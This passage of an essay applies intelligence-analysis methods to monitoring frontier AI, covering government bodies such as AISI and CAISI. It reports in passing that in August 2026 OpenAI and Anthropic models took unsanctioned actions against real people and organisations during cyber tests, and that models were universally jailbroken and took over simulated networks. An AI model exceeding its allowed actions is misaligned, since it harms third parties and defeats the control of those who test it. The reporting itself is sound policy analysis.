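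Neither the American nor the British rules require this arithmetic, and few analysts could defend a ratio of exactly four. Doing it is still a useful check, because it makes them consider how likely they would be to see the same evidence if they were wrong.

### Stating probability, confidence and dissent

Both countries attach percentages to the words analysts use for probability. The British ranges come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which calls its scale the probability yardstick.

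| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
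| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The two scales don't quite match. At 43%, the probability after the imagery alone, an American analyst would call the model "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more alarming. At 75%, both would say "likely". The British scale also has gaps, so the 92% that results from double-counting falls between "highly likely" and "almost certain".

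Without an agreed scale, misunderstandings can be serious. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote that phrase meant about 30%, but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Analysts state how likely a claim is to be true and, separately, their confidence, meaning how well founded that estimate is. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. In the invented case, the analyst might write: "The laboratory has likely trained a model above the threshold. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends heavily on one person whose access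 we have not confirmed." The analyst should then name indicators that would change the assessment, such as a second source with separate access.

ODNI wants the customer to know when agencies disagree significantly. The minister might learn, for example, that one agency believes the human source and another does not. This is more useful than compromise wording that hides the reason for the disagreement.

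### Curveball and Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. They changed their judgement mainly because of reports about mobile laboratories, which the WMD Commission found had come almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. After the war, investigators found no evidence of the laboratories. In May 2004, the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabricated.

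Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not give the Americans direct access to him. It passed his statements to the human intelligence arm of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Officials there did not try to establish whether he was truthful. They saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought validation was the analysts' job. The analysts found his technical descriptions plausible, but they couldn't do the checks that fell to the collectors.

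The 2002 estimate attributed its claim about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three other people had reported on the laboratories, but only once each. One retracted his story after the war. The CIA and a foreign service had judged another to be a fabricator months before the estimate, but nobody withdrew his report and analysts used it again.

In the invented example, a hundred reports from one man should not be treated as a hundred separate reasons to multiply the odds. If he would have told the same story whether or not it was true, his reports should not change the odds at all. Analysts were still careful in December 2000, when they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm production. By October 2001 they were asserting, again based on Curveball's reports, that Iraq continued to produce at least three biological agents.

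Analysts also explained away evidence against him. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The CIA took years of fruitless searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. A failed search is evidence against the laboratories' existence, though often weak evidence. If a search would miss hidden laboratories nine times out of ten, each independent failure should cut the odds that they exist by a tenth.

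The claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger is a purer case of circular reporting. The CIA had three reports of the deal from a foreign intelligence service, and eventually concluded that all three derived from forged documents. The State Department's intelligence bureau had warned of serious doubts in October 2002, but the CIA kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning those doubts. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it immediately saw that they were forgeries, one of which referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

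Congress responded in the 2004 intelligence reform act by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty and confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the first version of Directive 203 implemented this requirement in 2007.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts had made the opposite mistake about Soviet nuclear technology. In 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) gave the same earliest date. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and that October the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) recorded the discrepancy between forecast and test. Burr's *Intelligence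 and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* calls the CIA's projections "significantly off-base".

The estimators had admitted that they could not determine the project's exact status, but they still gave an earliest date for a test. A reader could easily mistake that date for a firm limit, and the test came about ten months before it. Stating a small probability of an earlier test would have been more honest. The estimators worked partly from physical inputs, including uranium stocks and signs of a plutonium plant, but such inputs don't show how well engineers use them. Analysts now face the same problem when they estimate what an AI developer could train with its chips.

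This kind of error is more typical than the one over Iraq. A researcher writing for the political science site Good Authority found that, since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. Assessments were also less accurate for larger and more complex programmes.

### How accurate analysts are

Famous failures are weak evidence of how often analysts are right, and most agencies don't measure their analysts' accuracy. Canada is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts determined what had happened.

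The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. They were also underconfident, as events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to leave out many forecasts. Analysts had worded about 16% of the original set too vaguely to assign a number, and about a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. When Mandel and Barnes counted the vague forecasts as 50%, the score rose from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good.

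An American study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), found that intelligence reports were less accurate than a prediction market. The study used 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. These estimates were compared with an internal market in which intelligence staff traded points on the same questions. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give roughly a 70% chance, only a third happened.

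In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers' own opinions had influenced their interpretations of the reports. He also found that the readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. This makes it hard to attribute the market's advantage to the wisdom of crowds, or to blame the analysts who wrote the reports for the errors. But the study does show a communication problem, because readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a later review of the Canadian work, found that accuracy also dropped substantially when readers relied on their own interpretation of the words for probability, and recommends using numbers instead.

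Officials without a formal process do much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed 63,130 quick survey answers from 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57–58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The officials were giving first impressions, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers, which may explain the difference.

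It's doubtful how far this carries over to AI. The Canadian forecasts covered at most about a year ahead and dealt with countries the analysts had studied for years. A typical one was that neither of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. AI analysts have a much shorter history to learn from, and it may mislead them if progress speeds up. They also get less feedback. Election results are public, but outsiders may never learn whether a laboratory had an unreleased model on a given date.

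The officials' overconfidence probably carries over to AI monitoring, since the survey found it in almost every subject and in questions about both present facts and future events. The record on nuclear programmes is likely the best guide to what else carries over, because those programmes, like AI development, involved hidden technical work. Nicholas Miller studied 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved with time. That improvement took years, and AI analysts may not have that long.

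### A real judgement: AI and the cyber threat to 2027

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, already publishes assessments of AI that follow these rules. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC described its method with the words "We fuse all-source information". The follow-up, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and uses the British yardstick.

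| Judgement | Term used | Yardstick range |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective | Almost certainly | 95% to below 100% |
| AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break into systems | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
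| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |

A company that runs a power station, for instance, can see that the NCSC gave fully automated attacks a 25–35% chance, which is too high to ignore. But the published text has no confidence ratings and doesn't show which kind of source supports which judgement, so readers can't tell whether the estimate comes from intelligence about hackers, tests of AI models or expert opinion.

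The NCSC is also inconsistent about how certain it is. Straight after calling fully automated attacks unlikely, it writes that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This sounds certain, although the previous sentence leaves roughly a 30% chance that it's wrong. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network unaided. That result makes the flat statement about skilled attackers look too strong. It doesn't refute the judgement that such attacks are unlikely, because the network had no active defenders and unlikely things do happen. The NCSC had also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

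In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive gave a much more urgent warning, jointly with the heads of other cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. They wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models were expected to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

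The agencies' sentence is about a transformation of capabilities, and they did not predict when a severe attack would happen. So their statement doesn't directly contradict the NCSC's assessment from 13 months earlier, though the tone had clearly changed. Some readers still took it to mean that severe AI-enabled attacks were months away. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, for example, presented it as a warning that models "capable of wreaking havoc" would be publicly available within months.

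The agencies gave no probabilities, confidence levels or sources, and did not explain how their view related to earlier assessments. This is understandable, because they were trying to persuade company leaders to patch software faster and replace old systems. But nobody could score the prediction later, since it's unclear what would count as a transformation. The signatures of six agency heads from five countries also add less weight than they seem to, because the agencies share threat information and may all have relied on the same evidence.

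## The government bodies that assess AI

Agencies in Britain and the United States already do parts of this work. Most of what they publish is based on model evaluation, so they look more like single-source agencies than all-source ones.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has close ties to the intelligence community, though it isn't an intelligence agency itself. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community, and it works with the NCSC.

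The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release. It gets early access through agreements, not legal powers. It reports a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have committed to working with it in memoranda with the British government. Whittlestone and Clark, by contrast, wanted officials to have only the access that an ordinary customer has.

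The cyber tests come closest to what Whittlestone and Clark meant by monitoring, because AISI gives the same task to one model after another. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released models had also completed it by that summer.

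"The Last Ones" is a fairly easy network to attack, since its builders planted a way in and nobody defends it. AISI also has a hardened range with no planted route, which is the one two OpenAI models took over unaided. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were again no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the best models had gone from taking over a weakly defended network to taking over a hardened one in about eight months.

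This result shows what the two models can do, but not whether any criminal group or foreign state is using such models. To judge that, analysts have to combine the result with intelligence on the attackers. The NCSC does this in its all-source assessments of AI and cyber attacks, so in Britain one organisation tests the models and another combines the results with intelligence.

UK AISI does more than report test results. According to a job advertisement, it has a Strategic Awareness team that tracks indicators and briefs decision-makers. Of AISI's work, this sounds most like an all-source desk, but the briefings aren't public, so it's hard to know which sources the team combines. AISI also lists "state awareness", meaning keeping policymakers up to date on frontier AI, as one of three main ways its research is meant to have an effect.

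UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of testing for the public. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, for an earlier generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the protections of every system they tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that the *Trends Report* makes no policy recommendations. Intelligence analysts don't make them either, but they would usually also tell officials what the trend means for a decision the officials face.

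In August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute changed its testing protocols as a result. Unlike an analyst studying satellite pictures, a government that tests dangerous models has to contain them so that its work doesn't accidentally harm anyone.

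### CAISI and the comparison with China

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the laboratory that ran the large face-recognition test. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its work so far appeared under the older name.

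America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which testing alone can't provide. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads assessments of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and coordinates with the Intelligence Community.

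By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five developers. That month it announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, these agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified settings and study versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

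CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates an open-weight model, which anyone can download, released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai's released model was therefore about six months behind in general and four months behind in cyber. The minister wanted this kind of answer about the foreign developer, but the assessment covers only a model that is already public.

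CAISI used two sources, its own tests and the developer's claims, and set them side by side. Z.ai claimed a coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it as significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself and kept private. Some of its scores, in per cent, were:

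| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public, science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public, cyber) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench, the private one. GLM-5.2 may have seen some of the public problems in training, which could explain the difference. PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, since most models do well on the older public test.

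To combine tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and tasks on one scale of ability and difficulty. It can then compare models that did not all take exactly the same tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

$$\frac{\text{odds for model A}}{\text{odds for model B}} = 10^{(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)/400}$$

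If model B solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time.

CAISI combined its measurements carefully and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, but all of its evidence was of one kind. It had no information on Z.ai's chips or unreleased models. Its error bars cover statistical uncertainty in the scores, while an intelligence analyst's confidence rating would also cover the possibility that the tests measure the wrong thing. CAISI also doesn't give a percentage for what it means by "probably".

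The British and American institutes can also work quickly. They published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot's planned deadline for making it available to download. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. So before anyone could download the model, officials knew it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

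### The June 2026 order and the NSA

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that assigned much of the work on AI cyber capabilities to agencies other than CAISI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, is only consulted.

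The same three agencies had to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The public release may come later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

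Commentators disagree about whether this review is really voluntary. The order calls the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) accepts that it is "voluntary in form" but points to how much machinery it creates. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary "in name only". A developer can legally refuse, but the practical consequences of refusing are harder to judge because the framework is secret. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it was completed in August with no published document, testing metrics or start date. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing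 Framework* reported that the administration later that year declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that, according to a top official, the NSA wants access to "all" AI models. The agency had taken a key role in the voluntary programme, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

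An agency that both intercepts foreign communications and tests American models could combine the two kinds of evidence, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do alone. For example, it could intercept a message in which a foreign engineer describes what an unreleased model can do, and then measure which American models can do the same. But the order covers only cyber capabilities and doesn't call for a combined assessment of AI progress.

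### What CAISI still publishes

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

If there was a complete halt, it didn't last. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment until 22 February 2027. The draft is about measuring how much AI helps a person do something they couldn't do before. By early December, NIST had also added an item on GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

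The list has no separate evaluation of an American model since June. The reported instruction may be the reason, but CAISI's best-known earlier reports were also about Chinese models. As the table above shows, those reports still include some information about American models, but only the ones CAISI chose for comparison.

Outside partners have also published some material. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which averaged around 50% accuracy and often answered questions even after identifying that the answer could be misused. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, thinks that companies can build such tests for any field but that government has to do the analysis and make the decisions. This is close to the division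 of work in the 2021 proposal.

### A joint warning about copied models

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned about Chinese attempts to copy American models through distillation and called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Of the public American documents, this joint warning looks most like a finished intelligence product. Three agencies agreed on one message for people who could act on it. The NSA collects foreign signals, the FBI can investigate inside the United States, and CISA works with the companies that need to protect themselves. The 9/11 Commission had criticized agencies for not combining foreign and domestic information, and issuing a joint warning at least gives them a reason to do so.

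How much the warning adds to the evidence depends on where the agencies got their information. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation, based on its own server logs. If the agencies relied mainly on company logs, their signatures draw attention to the claim but barely make it more likely to be true. If the NSA had also intercepted the laboratories discussing the practice, the warning would corroborate the claim.

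### Secrecy, access, law and political pressure

Budd argues against secrecy, saying that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Foreign governments also benefit. After AISI evaluated Claude Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A shared public baseline also makes an agency's mistakes easier to notice.

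There are good reasons for some secrecy. The Journal's headline linked the restrictions on CAISI to growing national security concerns, and Budd himself accepts that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. Fenkell adds that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need some that no model has seen. But that is a stronger reason to hide the questions than the results. CAISI published GLM-5.2's PortBench score without publishing PortBench, and AISI reported its December result even though it was alarming. The American government could likewise publish the results of many of its own tests without releasing the questions, perhaps after a delay that gives companies time to fix weaknesses.

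Dependence on developers is a more serious problem for AISI and CAISI. An evaluator knows that a company that dislikes its findings could offer less access next time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders' knowledge should not depend on one firm's voluntary disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

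Developers get outside help with security in return. CyberScoop describes how OpenAI has worked with both institutes and wants more of this help in finding and fixing security flaws. The test of whether that is enough to keep developers cooperating will come when an evaluator finds something that would delay a profitable release.

Mandatory evaluation would remove the threat of withdrawal but wouldn't be enough by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would miss many deadlines, so in practice the requirement would hold only for models it had the capacity to evaluate in time.

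US law lets intelligence agencies collect far less about "US persons" than about foreigners, and "US persons" includes most companies incorporated in the United States. So the NSA can try to intercept a Chinese laboratory's messages, but it can't simply do the same to OpenAI. These limits protect people from surveillance by their own government, and wanting to monitor AI more closely is a poor reason to weaken them.

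Voluntary access avoids much of this problem because the company consents. A civilian body such as CAISI can also run the tests and pass on only what other agencies need. The order requires confidentiality and intellectual property protections for models that developers share. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, suggests further safeguards against a state abusing its reporting powers, including oversight boards, expiry dates and limits on what it may use the data for. Governments can still test only domestic models early and spy only on foreign developers.

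Political pressure is the hardest of these objections to answer. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. An organisation with that mission has a reason to find Chinese models weak or dangerous. ODNI's standards require intelligence analysts to work independently of political considerations, but they don't cover CAISI, which is outside the Intelligence Community. AISI is also part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

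CAISI's published work is some evidence against crude bias. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Outsiders can repeat many of its tests, because the weights and several of the benchmarks are public. Bias in what CAISI doesn't publish is much harder to check. A reader who sees only reports on Chinese models can't tell whether American models had worse problems, so the White House could make Chinese models look worse by comparison by withholding reports on American ones, even if every published score were accurate.

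### Compulsory reporting or an independent monitor

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for compulsory reporting to governments, on the grounds that they must know when to restrain AI development and should know this before AI systems can automate AI research. At a minimum, developers would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and the law would protect employees who raise concerns. These reports would cover much of what outsiders now estimate from satellite pictures and sales figures, and would go beyond the incident reports that California and New York require.

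The paper concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A government could therefore receive every report on time and still not know when to act. It would need analysts who can interpret the reports and compare them with other evidence.

Bollinger and colleagues would instead give the monitoring to a federated body independent of developers and of any single state. It would be less exposed to the problems in Washington, since no one government could stop it from publishing. But it would have no power to demand the private records that Bollinger and colleagues consider among the most informative.

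To be independent, a body also needs specific rules, not just a founding statement. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) outlines rules for a narrower body that would judge AI laboratories' and funds' answers about who controls them, but would not test models. No organisation it judges could have a seat, no contributor could provide more than 20% of its money, and it would dissolve if no laboratory or fund took part within two years. The last rule reflects how much such bodies depend on cooperation.

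Governments could adopt both proposals by requiring the reports and giving an independent body enough of the data to check their conclusions. This would make it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding. I expect governments would resist sharing the most sensitive material, though, and companies would worry about leaks. Neither arrangement would reveal much about a foreign developer whose own government refuses to cooperate. *The Closing Window* also recommends that governments track AI progress in other countries, for which they would still need their intelligence agencies.
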